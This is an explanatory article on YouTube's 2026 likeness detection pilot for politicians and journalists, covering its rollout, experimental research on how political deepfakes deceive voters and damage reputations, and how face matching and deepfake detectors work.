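# YouTube's likeness detection for politicians and journalists

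## What did YouTube announce in March 2026?

On 10 March 2026, YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. Until then, the tool had served mainly creators, the people who make videos for YouTube. It searches newly uploaded videos for the faces of people who have signed up. YouTube then shows them the videos in which AI may have created or altered their face, and they can ask YouTube to remove a video.

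The videos at issue are deepfakes. A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. For example, it might appear to show a candidate withdrawing from a race or a newsreader recommending an investment. A person's likeness is the features by which others recognise them. In March 2026 the tool covered only the face, and YouTube announced the addition of voice six months later.

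### What the pilot group received

Two YouTube vice presidents, Amjad Hanif for creator products and Leslie Miller for government affairs and public policy, described the offer in a short blog post, *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. To become an enrolled person, a member of the group must verify their identity by sending YouTube a government ID and a video selfie. YouTube then checks new uploads for their face and lists the matches, meaning videos that may show them, for review. If the enrolled person objects to a match, they can file a removal request, a complaint under YouTube's privacy rules asking the company to take down a video that imitates them. YouTube's staff decide the outcome. Hanif and Miller warned that "detection does not guarantee removal" and promised to keep protecting parody and satire, including of world leaders.

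Politicians and reporters could already report deepfakes of themselves. Hanif had made the same point about creators six months earlier, in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025), saying that they could already request the removal of AI fakes through the privacy process and that the technology would "scale that protection". Social media companies had "largely relied on users to report fake material", according to Rocha (2026) in *YouTube adds tool to help public figures report fake videos*, so a campaign had to search for fakes of its candidate or wait until a supporter sent a link. With likeness detection, YouTube does this searching for the pilot group, though a campaign still has to report the fakes itself.

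YouTube compares the tool to Content ID, its older system for copyright. Copyright holders such as record labels and film studios supply files of their work, and YouTube checks uploads against those files. When it finds a copy, the copyright holder can block the video, track its audience or collect the money it earns. The two systems search in a similar way, but in March 2026 an enrolled person had much weaker powers than a copyright holder. They could look at a match and ask YouTube to remove it, but they could not block it themselves or earn money from it. YouTube was considering a way for people to make money from their likeness, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*.

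### What YouTube kept back

YouTube did not disclose who was in the pilot. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site about online advertising, noted that Hanif and Miller gave no number of participants, named no eligible countries and did not explain how YouTube had chosen or contacted people. When Axios asked who had access, and specifically about President Trump, YouTube declined to answer. Gizmodo's *YouTube Expands AI Deepfake Detection Tool to Politicians* reports the same refusal, though a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company planned a "broad international rollout" over the following weeks and months.

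Deepfakes of President Trump circulate widely, so he had an obvious use for the tool. Gizmodo noted that he and his administration also post AI-generated material using the likenesses of political opponents and people in the media. It would therefore have been useful to know whether Trump could search for fakes of himself and whether the people he depicts could search for fakes of themselves.

YouTube could plausibly justify keeping such a list private, since a forger who had it would know whose faces YouTube was not looking for. That would not explain why YouTube also withheld the size of the group and the countries. Those omissions mattered in an election year because nobody outside the company could check whether challengers had the same access as incumbents, or whether a candidate for a state legislature had any chance of an invitation.

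### The reasons YouTube gave

Miller told journalists on a call that Axios reported that the expansion "is really about the integrity of the public conversation" and that the risks of AI impersonation were "particularly high for those in the civic space". Hanif and Miller wrote in their post that the people at the centre of public debate "need reliable tools to protect their identities". They said they were starting small to make sure the tool "meets their unique needs", but did not say what those needs were or how they differed from a creator's. They also restated YouTube's support for the NO FAKES Act, a US bill on AI replicas of real people.

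Gizmodo reported two facts that Hanif and Miller left out. The US congressional midterms were less than eight months away, and YouTube had itself made it easier to produce the kind of deepfakes it was now offering protection against. In 2025 it had built a version of Veo 3, Google's video-generating model, into Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos.

YouTube also has a commercial interest in likeness detection. People watched more than 35 billion hours of news on the platform in 2025, according to *3 ways YouTube is helping news organizations build for the future* (Feldman, 2026). Feldman, who runs YouTube's partnerships with news organisations and civic bodies, did not define what counts as news, so the number is rough. Still, it suggests why YouTube might worry about viewers who can no longer tell a reporter from an AI-generated copy.

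### The figure of 4 million creators

Reports of the March announcement often included a large number. For example, Small (2026) writes in *YouTube’s New Tool Lets Politicians Hunt Down AI Deepfakes of Themselves* that the technology "launched last year for 4 million YouTube creators". This is almost certainly the number of people YouTube offered the tool to, not the number who enrolled.

The 4 million are the members of the YouTube Partner Program, which shares revenue with eligible creators. To use likeness detection, each member has to opt in, agree to a biometric search, and submit an ID and a selfie video, according to YouTube's help page. It is hard to believe that the whole membership did so within five months. TheWrap's *YouTube Expands AI Deepfake Detection Tool to Journalists, Politicians* reports that YouTube enlisted 5,000 creators to try the tool in October 2025. That would fit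 a first wave of invitations, with the rest of the program to follow.

The 4 million figure is only an approximate count of people with access. In an undated post about changes to the program, YouTube put its size at "over 3 million creators", which may reflect looser rounding or a change in membership. Some members could not have signed up, because the tool was closed to minors and unavailable in certain countries. Hanif and Miller did not say in March how many people had enrolled. The 4 million therefore does not measure how many faces YouTube was searching for, and any rate of use calculated from it would be far too low.

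### From a privacy rule to general access

In June 2024, YouTube revised its privacy process so that people could request the removal of AI-made or AI-altered content that simulates them, "including their face or voice", as YouTube later described it. Every removal request made through likeness detection relies on that change. At the time, the company lacked a way to find the videos.

In December 2024, YouTube announced a partnership with Creative Artists Agency (CAA), one of the largest talent agencies in the United States. Bryan Lourd, the agency's chief executive, said in YouTube's announcement that talks had begun earlier that year. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), YouTube planned to start with award-winning actors and leading athletes from the American basketball and football leagues, then move on to top creators. Gizmodo says testing started in 2024, but TechCrunch reported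 at the time of the CAA announcement that tests would begin early the next year, so 2025 is more likely.

YouTube named its first creator testers on 9 April 2025. Rijo lists six channels: MrBeast, Mark Rober, Doctor Mike, Marques Brownlee, Flow Podcast and Estude Matemática. All had large audiences, and so a fair chance of attracting imitators. In September YouTube said that the whole Partner Program would get the tool. Some headlines reported this as if it had already happened, but the rollout began on 21 October 2025. YouTube's *The latest news we announced in October* confirms the month, stating that the company had "started rolling out" the technology to creators in the program.

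The pilot for officials, candidates and journalists followed on 10 March 2026. On 21 April, YouTube extended access to the entertainment industry, including talent agencies, management companies and the celebrities they represent. CAA, UTA, WME and Untitled Management had helped adapt the tool. The celebrities could use it "regardless of whether they have a YouTube channel", according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May, YouTube stopped requiring Partner Program membership and opened the tool to every creator aged 18 or over, but still called it experimental.

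After that, YouTube mostly changed what the tool does rather than who may use it. In August it introduced likeness claims, which can block a video and which the uploader can dispute (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). In September it announced that the tool would extend to voice, but reports disagree on when. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes the change as already under way, while Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, says it will come after a version for mobile phones. On 4 December YouTube said it now detects AI-simulated singing voices, a step that Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, presented as a protection for musicians.

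### Whether access widened as promised

Hanif and Miller had written of "plans to significantly expand access over the coming months", and Axios understood the goal to be access for any government official, political candidate or journalist. YouTube reached that goal differently from how the March announcement suggested, by opening the tool to adults in general. Likeness detection is now "available to all adult users, including government officials, journalists, and political candidates", according to Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, an undated page on the company's election work. A candidate for a county office therefore no longer needed an invitation. If the change reached candidates with the May opening, they had at least five months to enrol before the midterms on 3 November.

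Two limits remained. When YouTube opened the tool to all adult creators in May, it was still unavailable in some countries, which YouTube does not name on its help page. This makes the promise of a broad international rollout hard for politicians outside the United States to check. The ordinary procedure also requires the person who enrols to own or manage a YouTube channel, as Rijo still described in November 2026. YouTube expressly waived the need for a channel for entertainers in April. Google's phrase "all adult users" might imply the same for politicians and reporters, but this is unclear. Most national politicians have a channel anyway, but a newspaper reporter who never appears on video may well not, and would have to open one or become a manager of the newspaper's.

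Google kept promoting the tool to politicians and journalists as the elections approached. On 9 September 2026, in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), its vice president for trust and safety listed ways for candidates and journalists to request the removal of AI imagery on YouTube among the company's election measures. Later that month YouTube gathered more than 100 news organisations in New York. Feldman's account of the meeting, published on 1 October, a month before the vote, includes likeness detection among the tools on offer to newsrooms. *YouTube news viewing passed 35 billion hours in 2025* (Rijo, 2026) summarised the offer as a stronger check against fakes of a reporter's face and voice, and noted that few of the features YouTube described there had launch dates.

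## What harm do fakes of politicians and journalists do?

YouTube justified its March 2026 pilot by arguing that AI impersonation poses an especially high risk to people in civic life. Whether the risk is especially high depends on the type of harm. A deepfake can deceive voters about what a politician said or did, and it can damage the politician's reputation even among viewers who know it is fake. A fake of a journalist can make a false story more believable because viewers trust the journalist. Politicians can also dismiss genuine footage as fake because convincing fakes exist. Researchers have tested deception, reputational damage and false denials in experiments, but the evidence that fakes exploit trust in journalists comes mostly from individual cases.

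### How common the fakes are

The best running count for the 2026 midterms covers political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US election ads, began it on 28 May with *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it on 4 September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a further update from mid-October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the ads by then carried no notice that they used AI.

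| Date in 2026 | AI-made ads identified | Estimated spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% |
| 4 September | at least 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million | more than 70% |

The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having coders watch for deepfakes and other AI visuals. They call the result an undercount because US federal law does not require political ads to disclose AI. State laws vary, as two of the project's directors noted in October (Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). Without a disclaimer or a news report, a coder has to spot the AI by eye. Franz said in May that the team catches obvious deepfakes, such as a Maine ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate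 on the back, but misses subtler uses.

The rise from 33 ads to 220 probably overstates how fast the practice grew. In May the coders had just started and had not caught up with recent ads, so some of the ads they added later may already have been running. The share without a disclaimer may have grown for a similar reason, since a search for disclaimers finds the labelled ads first. Still, 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the start of April, which suggests some of the acceleration was real.

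The count covers ads on broadcast television, streaming television and online services, not videos uploaded to YouTube. Some of the ads may have run on YouTube, but the count does not show how many. It also includes ads that campaigns only enhanced with AI, which may not imitate anyone. As of late May, AI-made ads accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that campaigns and outside groups had spent on congressional and governors' races. The count does show that established political organisations pay for this material. As of September, Republican candidates and groups had sponsored 80% of the identified ads, and Democratic ones 11%.

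Ordinary uploads are harder to count. An analysis of fact-checks describes many videos with AI-made sound that imitate the voice of Keir Starmer as prime minister (*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026)). A sizeable group of these announce invented rules, such as a tax on Christmas decorations or health service charges for people over 60. The pictures are usually incidental, for example muted real footage or slides, and a search for faces would find little in the slides.

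Most fakes also reach few people. In Canada's 2025 election, accounts with small followings posted most of the synthetic images, and the images drew little attention, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025). Highly realistic fabrications were rare but attracted more engagement than most other political categories, so a candidate still has to worry about the one fake that spreads. Among misleading videos, crude edits and real footage with a false description are more common than deepfakes, as Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler point out in *Beyond Credibility*.

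### Whether voters believe them

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports that a deepfake video deceived people about as often as audio or text did, though many people had expected video to deceive voters more than older kinds of false news. The experiment ran in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Participants saw a feed that resembled Facebook's, and some feeds included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run in that year's Democratic presidential primary. The video deceived 42% of participants, an audio version 44% and a text version 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video did not hurt opinions of Warren significantly more than a conventional attack ad did.

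A fake that deceives four viewers in ten is harmful, even if the effect of deepfakes looks small in the comparison with text. The experiment is evidence against the idea that video gives a forger a special advantage, but it doesn't show how much harm false stories do, whatever their form.

More recent results look worse. Utah Valley University's announcement *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) describes an experiment with a politically representative sample of US voters. The researchers found no significant difference in how persuasive AI-made and real videos were. Only 15% to 19% of Democrats, Republicans and independents recognised the deepfakes, and people who called themselves extremely familiar with the technology did no better than people who knew nothing about it. However, the announcement gives neither a sample size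 nor an effect size, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the fakes were equally persuasive.

Participants in an Irish experiment with homemade deepfakes were much harder to fool. Between 76% and 78% recognised the false stories, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, although 33% called a true story false. Fakes of Mary Lou McDonald, the leader of Sinn Féin, did not change how participants intended to vote.

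Much of this variation probably comes from what the fakes depict. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21% identified a fake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one of President Trump announcing his resignation. The Utah researchers chose a fictional policy issue, so their participants knew nothing that could contradict the video. They also used AI tools that were several years newer.

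Lucas concludes that the more controversial an invented event is, the less people believe it, which limits its power to start a scandal. But a plausible fake, such as one of a candidate appearing to change position on a local tax, could lose the candidate votes without looking suspicious. So far, harm to elections is feared but not demonstrated. The experiments show that deepfakes can deceive people and shift their opinions, but none shows that a deepfake has changed an election result.

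### Damage that survives disbelief

A deepfake can reduce support for a politician even among viewers who doubt it is real. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part. The Americans watched either a genuine address or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an anti-immigrant speech.

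Participants in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among people who had supported them. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded within a week, though, so a candidate could probably recover from a fake that appeared months before the vote, but not from one that appeared two days before it.

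A label may not solve the problem if viewers can disbelieve a fake and still hold it against its target. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) measured the effect of warnings. In their first two experiments, American participants watched a video of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning impossible to say.

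The second experiment had 275 participants in seven groups. Those who saw the deepfake without a warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 2.14. Those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake gave him 0.62. A control group, for whom background noise covered the confession, gave him −0.29. The warning removed about three-fifths of the effect. The remaining gap between warned viewers and the control group was 0.60 standard deviations, a moderate effect by the usual conventions, compared with 0.96 in the first experiment, which had 175 participants. The third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, used a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. The warning cut the share who judged her guilty because of the video from 88% to 56%.

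Some of these people had not believed the warning. But among participants who accepted that the video was fake, about half (54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments) still relied on it to reach a verdict. The artificial setting may explain this. Carter exists only in the story, and the video is almost the only evidence about him, so some participants may have been answering a question about the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

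The pattern held in larger samples. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a fictional politician as the driver. Warned viewers thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who had seen no video. The warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6% in the second (partial eta squared of 0.126 and 0.060).

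The accused politician never appears in that video, so a search for his face would not find it. During the 2026 Senate race in Texas, the Associated Press reported on a similar video, probably AI-made, in which a supposed former student of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, confesses something to the camera (MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026)). Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, thought it was probably the work of Storm-1516, a Russian network that had targeted Kamala Harris in 2024. A fake can also hurt officials without showing any specific person. In *False failures, real distrust*, a deepfake of an infrastructure failure raised Americans' distrust of their government by 0.24 standard deviations, though it had no such effect in Singapore.

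The largest and clearest effects come from experiments with invented people, and the more modest or short-lived ones from experiments with national politicians. The experiments also differ in other ways. Clark and Lewandowsky, like Spearing and colleagues, compared a deepfake with no evidence and asked for a verdict straight after the video, while Barari and colleagues compared it with other false news. But prior knowledge probably matters as well. Nobody had an opinion of John Carter before the experiment, whereas a viewer who has followed Pelosi for years can compare a fake with everything else she has said.

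If so, a convincing fake may do more harm to an unknown candidate for county office than to a national leader, though fewer people will make one. None of these experiments compares a famous politician with an obscure one, or either with a private citizen. So the evidence that public figures face a particular risk, as YouTube claims, is stronger for how often they are targeted than for how much each fake hurts them.

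### Borrowing the trust in journalists

The Associated Press also described a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. It includes photographs of Haya Akbik, who interned for Brown several years earlier, and attributes claims to her that she called "completely made up". She said the video harmed her reputation and Brown's. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged it a fairly low-tech fake with some use of AI. X took down the original posts and suspended the accounts, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares.

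The video's audience was small for a statewide race, so it is better evidence of injury to Akbik than of an effect on voters. It also shows how the harm can spread beyond people in public life. A former intern is neither a politician nor a reporter, and would not have been an obvious choice for YouTube's pilot. The makers imitated a news programme to make the accusations look like reporting.

Other forgers imitate well-known television hosts. In *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, Veltman (2026) reported for NPR in August on AI-made clips of late-night hosts, including Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart. Veltman says such clips are easier to make than other celebrity deepfakes and potentially more disruptive. One likely reason they are easier to make is that a host spends much of the programme behind a desk, talking to the camera. Kimmel and Stewart are comedians who comment on the news,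 so a viewer could easily mistake an invented monologue for their real opinion. The spread of these clips is documented, but not their effect on what viewers believe.

Forgers can also invent journalists instead of impersonating real ones. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under their names. Legitimate outlets published some of them. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, cites the case as a reason for readers to check bylines carefully. Likeness detection does not protect against invented reporters, because there is no real person to enrol.

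Spearing and colleagues indirectly tested how much a trusted speaker adds to a fake's persuasiveness. In their second experiment, a voiceover introduced the fake witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Participants thought the accused politician guiltier when the doctor made the accusation. The introduction accounted for about 10% of the variation in guilt scores, more than the warning did. This supports the fear that a fake of a trusted newsreader would be more persuasive than a fake of a stranger, although a doctor in a fictional town is only a rough substitute for a newsreader. Encouragingly, the warning also worked better against the doctor. The experiment did not examine what happens to the real person whose face a forger uses. Reporters have good reason to worry about that because they depend on their audience's trust.

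### Calling real footage fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fabricated. The existence of deepfakes makes this harm possible even when nobody has made one in the case in question.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022, that tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real stories fake. Participants read about, or in some cases watched, a real embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians. In most of the experiments, they then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. After a text report, the false denial raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations if it stressed that nobody can tell what is true any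 more, and by 0.21 if it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, it reduced the share of people unwilling to support the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

Video was much harder to deny. In three of four comparisons, claiming that the video was a deepfake brought no significant gain. In the fourth, in November 2022, just after the midterms, politicians who blamed their opponents gained 0.14 standard deviations.

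In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that politicians gained a lot by falsely calling a genuine clip a deepfake, whereas Schiff and colleagues had mostly found no gain. In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people, recruited through German-language social media and a survey platform, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The response accounted for 22% of the variation in scores.

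The results probably differ mainly because Schiff and colleagues compared a lie about a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms the offence. In the German experiment, greater doubt about the video explained only about a sixth of the liars' advantage. Much of the rest may arise because admitting fault hurts a politician, as it would even if deepfakes did not exist.

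Grohmann and colleagues offer two other explanations. Participants in the American experiments were somewhat familiar with half of the videos, which may have made those videos harder to doubt, and deepfakes have since become more realistic and better known. The second explanation is plausible, because the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between February 2021 and November 2022 in the surveys by Schiff and colleagues. The dividend for denying video may well have grown since then, but a sample of 182 people, most of them students, is not enough to establish that.

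Warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt genuine videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told participants that a genuine recording of Carter's confession was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of it fell from 90% to 66%, though a false warning made no significant difference in their third experiment. General warnings carry a similar risk. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants were told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the single fake, and nearly half labelled more than one video as fake. Partisanship also makes false denials easier to believe. The second experiment by Barari and colleagues used real leaked footage in which Obama seemed to hint at a post-election deal with Russia's president. Only 20% of Democrats accepted it as authentic, compared with 50% of Republicans.

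Outside the laboratory, the excuse can fail. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Ardol, a Sudanese public figure, claimed on social media that a recording was AI-generated. Only 1.9% of the responses accepted his claim. Many commenters pointed to inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not have produced. This is one case, and people who reply to a post are not a representative sample. But some commenters said Ardol was not important enough for anyone to fake. This bears on YouTube's premise, because if that reasoning is common, the prominence that attracts forgers to leading politicians also makes their false denials easier to believe.

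## How does the tool find a face?

To show a politician a deepfake of themselves, likeness detection has to establish that their face appears in a video and that AI made or altered the footage. Face matching compares the face in the video with a reference that the politician has supplied, and computers now do this very well. Deepfake detection has no such reference, so the software has to judge from the footage itself whether it is real, and it makes many more mistakes.

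YouTube documents the steps an enrolled person takes and outlines what its system does afterwards. It has not published the design of its face matcher or its deepfake detector, or how often either is wrong. The sequence from sign-up to review list is therefore well established, but any account of the mathematics has to rely on how face recognition generally works.

### Signing up

Enrolment begins in YouTube Studio, the website where people manage their channels. The person consents to the biometric search, scans a QR code to record the selfie video on a phone, and submits the video and their ID, according to Rijo. YouTube warns that verification can take up to five days, so a candidate who applied on Friday 30 October 2026 might have waited until the day after the midterms.

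The ID check prevents people from enrolling someone else's face. Without it, a stalker or a rival campaign could use the tool to follow every new video of their target. YouTube says verification helps prevent "fraudulent and abusive uses" of the system.

Everyone who appears on camera has to enrol separately. If an office shares one Google account, Google ties it to the first team member who completes its payments verification, and a colleague's ID then fails to match the name on file. YouTube recommends giving each person access to the channel through their own account. Colleagues with editing rights can review the matches, so a press office can do most of the routine work for a senator.

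YouTube uses the selfie video to create a likeness template, which Rijo describes as a mathematical representation of the face rather than a stored photograph. It also uses images of the person's face from videos they have uploaded. Face recognition usually works better with more views of a face, so a newspaper reporter who opened a channel only to enrol may get weaker protection than a senator with years of speeches online. YouTube does not disclose how much the extra images help.

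The selfie is more likely a reference for comparison than training data for the matching model. Face-recognition systems do not normally need retraining for each new person, and YouTube asks for separate, optional consent before it uses anyone's template to improve its models. TechSpot, a technology news site, gave a different account in October 2025, writing that the selfie is used to train the matching model.

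### One scan of each new upload

YouTube searches each new video once. Its system detects every face in the video, including those of people who have never enrolled, and compares them with the templates. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on faces that match nobody.

Content ID looks for copies of a particular recording. A deepfake may contain entirely new footage, so YouTube has no original file to compare it with. Likeness detection therefore has to recognise the same person in new images.

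Rijo reports that YouTube does not scan older videos. Users had uploaded more than 20 billion videos by April 2025. According to YouTube's press page, they upload more than 20 million a day on average. At that rate, they would upload roughly 4.8 billion between the start of the pilot on 10 March 2026 and the midterms on 3 November. Even for a candidate who enrolled on the first day, the tool would have searched fewer than a quarter as many videos by the midterms as had been uploaded by April 2025.

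Because the tool scans each video only once, the date of enrolment also matters. If a forger posts a fake in September and the candidate enrols in October, the tool probably won't find it, and the candidate's staff would have to find and report it themselves. If someone uploads the same fake again after the candidate enrols, the copy counts as a new video and the system should scan it.

### How a computer compares two faces

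YouTube does not explain how it compares a face with a template, but most modern face-recognition systems follow similar steps. The software locates the faces in a frame, then crops and rotates each one so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then turns each cropped face into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them.

The list is useful because engineers train the network on large numbers of photographs, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. No single number in the list represents a feature as simple as the width of the nose.

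Three Google researchers, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, described an influential version of this method in *FaceNet* (2015). They trained a network on groups of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. The network reduced each face to 128 numbers and, on a standard test, correctly classified 99.63% of pairs of photographs as showing the same person or different people. YouTube may now use a very different network, but a template that describes a face mathematically fits this general approach.

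To compare two lists, engineers often treat each one as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. For a template *a* and a face *b* from a new video, each with *n* numbers, the formula is:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. FaceNet measures the distance between the arrows' tips instead. Because it first scales every arrow to the same length, the two measures rank pairs of faces in the same order.

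Real systems use much longer lists, but three numbers keep the sums simple. Suppose the template is (2, 1, 2) and a face in a new video gives (2, 2, 1). The top of the formula is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each arrow has a length of 3, so the similarity is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. If a stranger's face gives (−2, 2, 1), the top of the formula is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

The system then applies a threshold, the minimum score at which it treats two faces as the same person. With a threshold of 0.5, the face that scored 0.89 is a match and the stranger's is not. Real scores are less clear-cut because a person's list changes with lighting, expression and age, and some strangers look alike.

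The method works on deepfakes because a forger tries to reproduce the features that identify the target. A good fake should score about as high as a real video, so face matching can find it but cannot distinguish it from real footage. A poor imitation would score lower and might fall below the threshold, though it would probably fool fewer viewers.

### How strict the threshold should be

A high threshold misses more videos of the enrolled person, while a low one produces more false matches. YouTube publishes no error rates, so this example uses invented numbers to show how sharp the trade-off can be. Suppose strangers' faces average a score of 0 against a template, the enrolled person's face averages 0.7, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

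| Threshold | Enrolled person's appearances missed | Strangers' faces wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1% | about 32 in a million |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.6 | 16% | about 1 in a billion |

Even an error rate of one in a million matters on a platform as large as YouTube. Suppose YouTube receives 20 million videos in a day, each showing one face, and none of the faces belongs to a particular enrolled person. With a false-match rate of one in a million, that person would get 20,000,000 × 0.000001 = 20 false matches a day. With a rate of one in a billion, they would get 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days.

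YouTube would prefer the lower rate of false matches, but in the bell-curve model, going from one in a million to one in a billion raises the share of missed appearances from about 1% to 16%. A candidate facing a damaging fake might accept 20 wrongly flagged videos a day for a better chance of finding it, but a part-time creator with no staff might well stop checking the list.

The real figure could be higher or lower than in the example. Many videos show several people, and an average of five faces per upload would turn 20 false matches a day into 100. But a system can remove some chance errors by checking a face in several frames. Extra frames will not remove mistakes caused by close relatives and lookalikes, or possibly those caused by a professional impersonator in good make-up.

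False matches are also unlikely to affect everyone equally. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested many face-recognition programs for the US standards agency NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. They found that false-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs, the rates were highest for East Asian, West African and East African faces and lowest for Eastern European faces, although some programs developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Face recognition has improved since 2019, and the tests did not cover YouTube's tool. But if even a tenfold gap remained, one politician might have 20 false matches a day and another 200 at the same threshold.

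### Telling real footage from AI-made footage

Face matching alone would be of little use to a prominent politician, because it would list every uploaded news report, speech and debate clip they appeared in. The tool therefore also has to estimate whether the footage is AI-made. YouTube says it looks for videos in which AI appears to have altered or generated the person's face, but doesn't explain how it decides. According to TechSpot, the review list in October 2025 showed how confident YouTube was that AI had generated each video. YouTube does not mention this rating on its help page, but a deepfake detector would naturally produce such a score.

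Deepfake detection is harder than face matching partly because AI-made video keeps changing, while a politician's face stays much the same from one year to the next. YouTube also has a verified recording of the face to match against, whereas a deepfake detector has to learn from examples what AI-made video looks like. It may pick up on small inconsistencies between frames, or on statistical patterns in the pixels that the eye cannot see. A new generator can leave different or fainter traces, which a detector trained on older examples may not recognise. Every video platform also compresses video to save space, which removes some of the detail detectors rely on.

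The boundary between real and AI-altered footage is also unclear. Qureshi (2026) reports in *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades* that YouTube is adding automatic dubbing to live broadcasts, so viewers may hear an artificial voice instead of the speaker's own. Stout describes an AI editor for Shorts that removes pauses and reorders clips on request. A genuine interview altered by these tools is a deepfake only if the result misrepresents what the person said or did, and a detector that looks for traces of AI cannot determine whether it does.

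Some AI-made videos are easier to identify because their generator marks them. Google, for example, puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into videos made with Veo. A watermark is much better evidence than a guess based on the pixels, but it helps only with videos from generators that add one. YouTube does not mention watermarks in its description of likeness detection, so it is unclear whether the tool looks for them.

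### How well detectors do on real-world fakes

Detectors often score very well on test sets of fakes that researchers build, but much worse on fakes that people circulate. Chandra and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, using about 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, both real and fake, from social media and users of a deepfake-detection service. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages.

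The detectors' scores are given as the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% fall would take a nearly perfect video detector to about the level of guessing.

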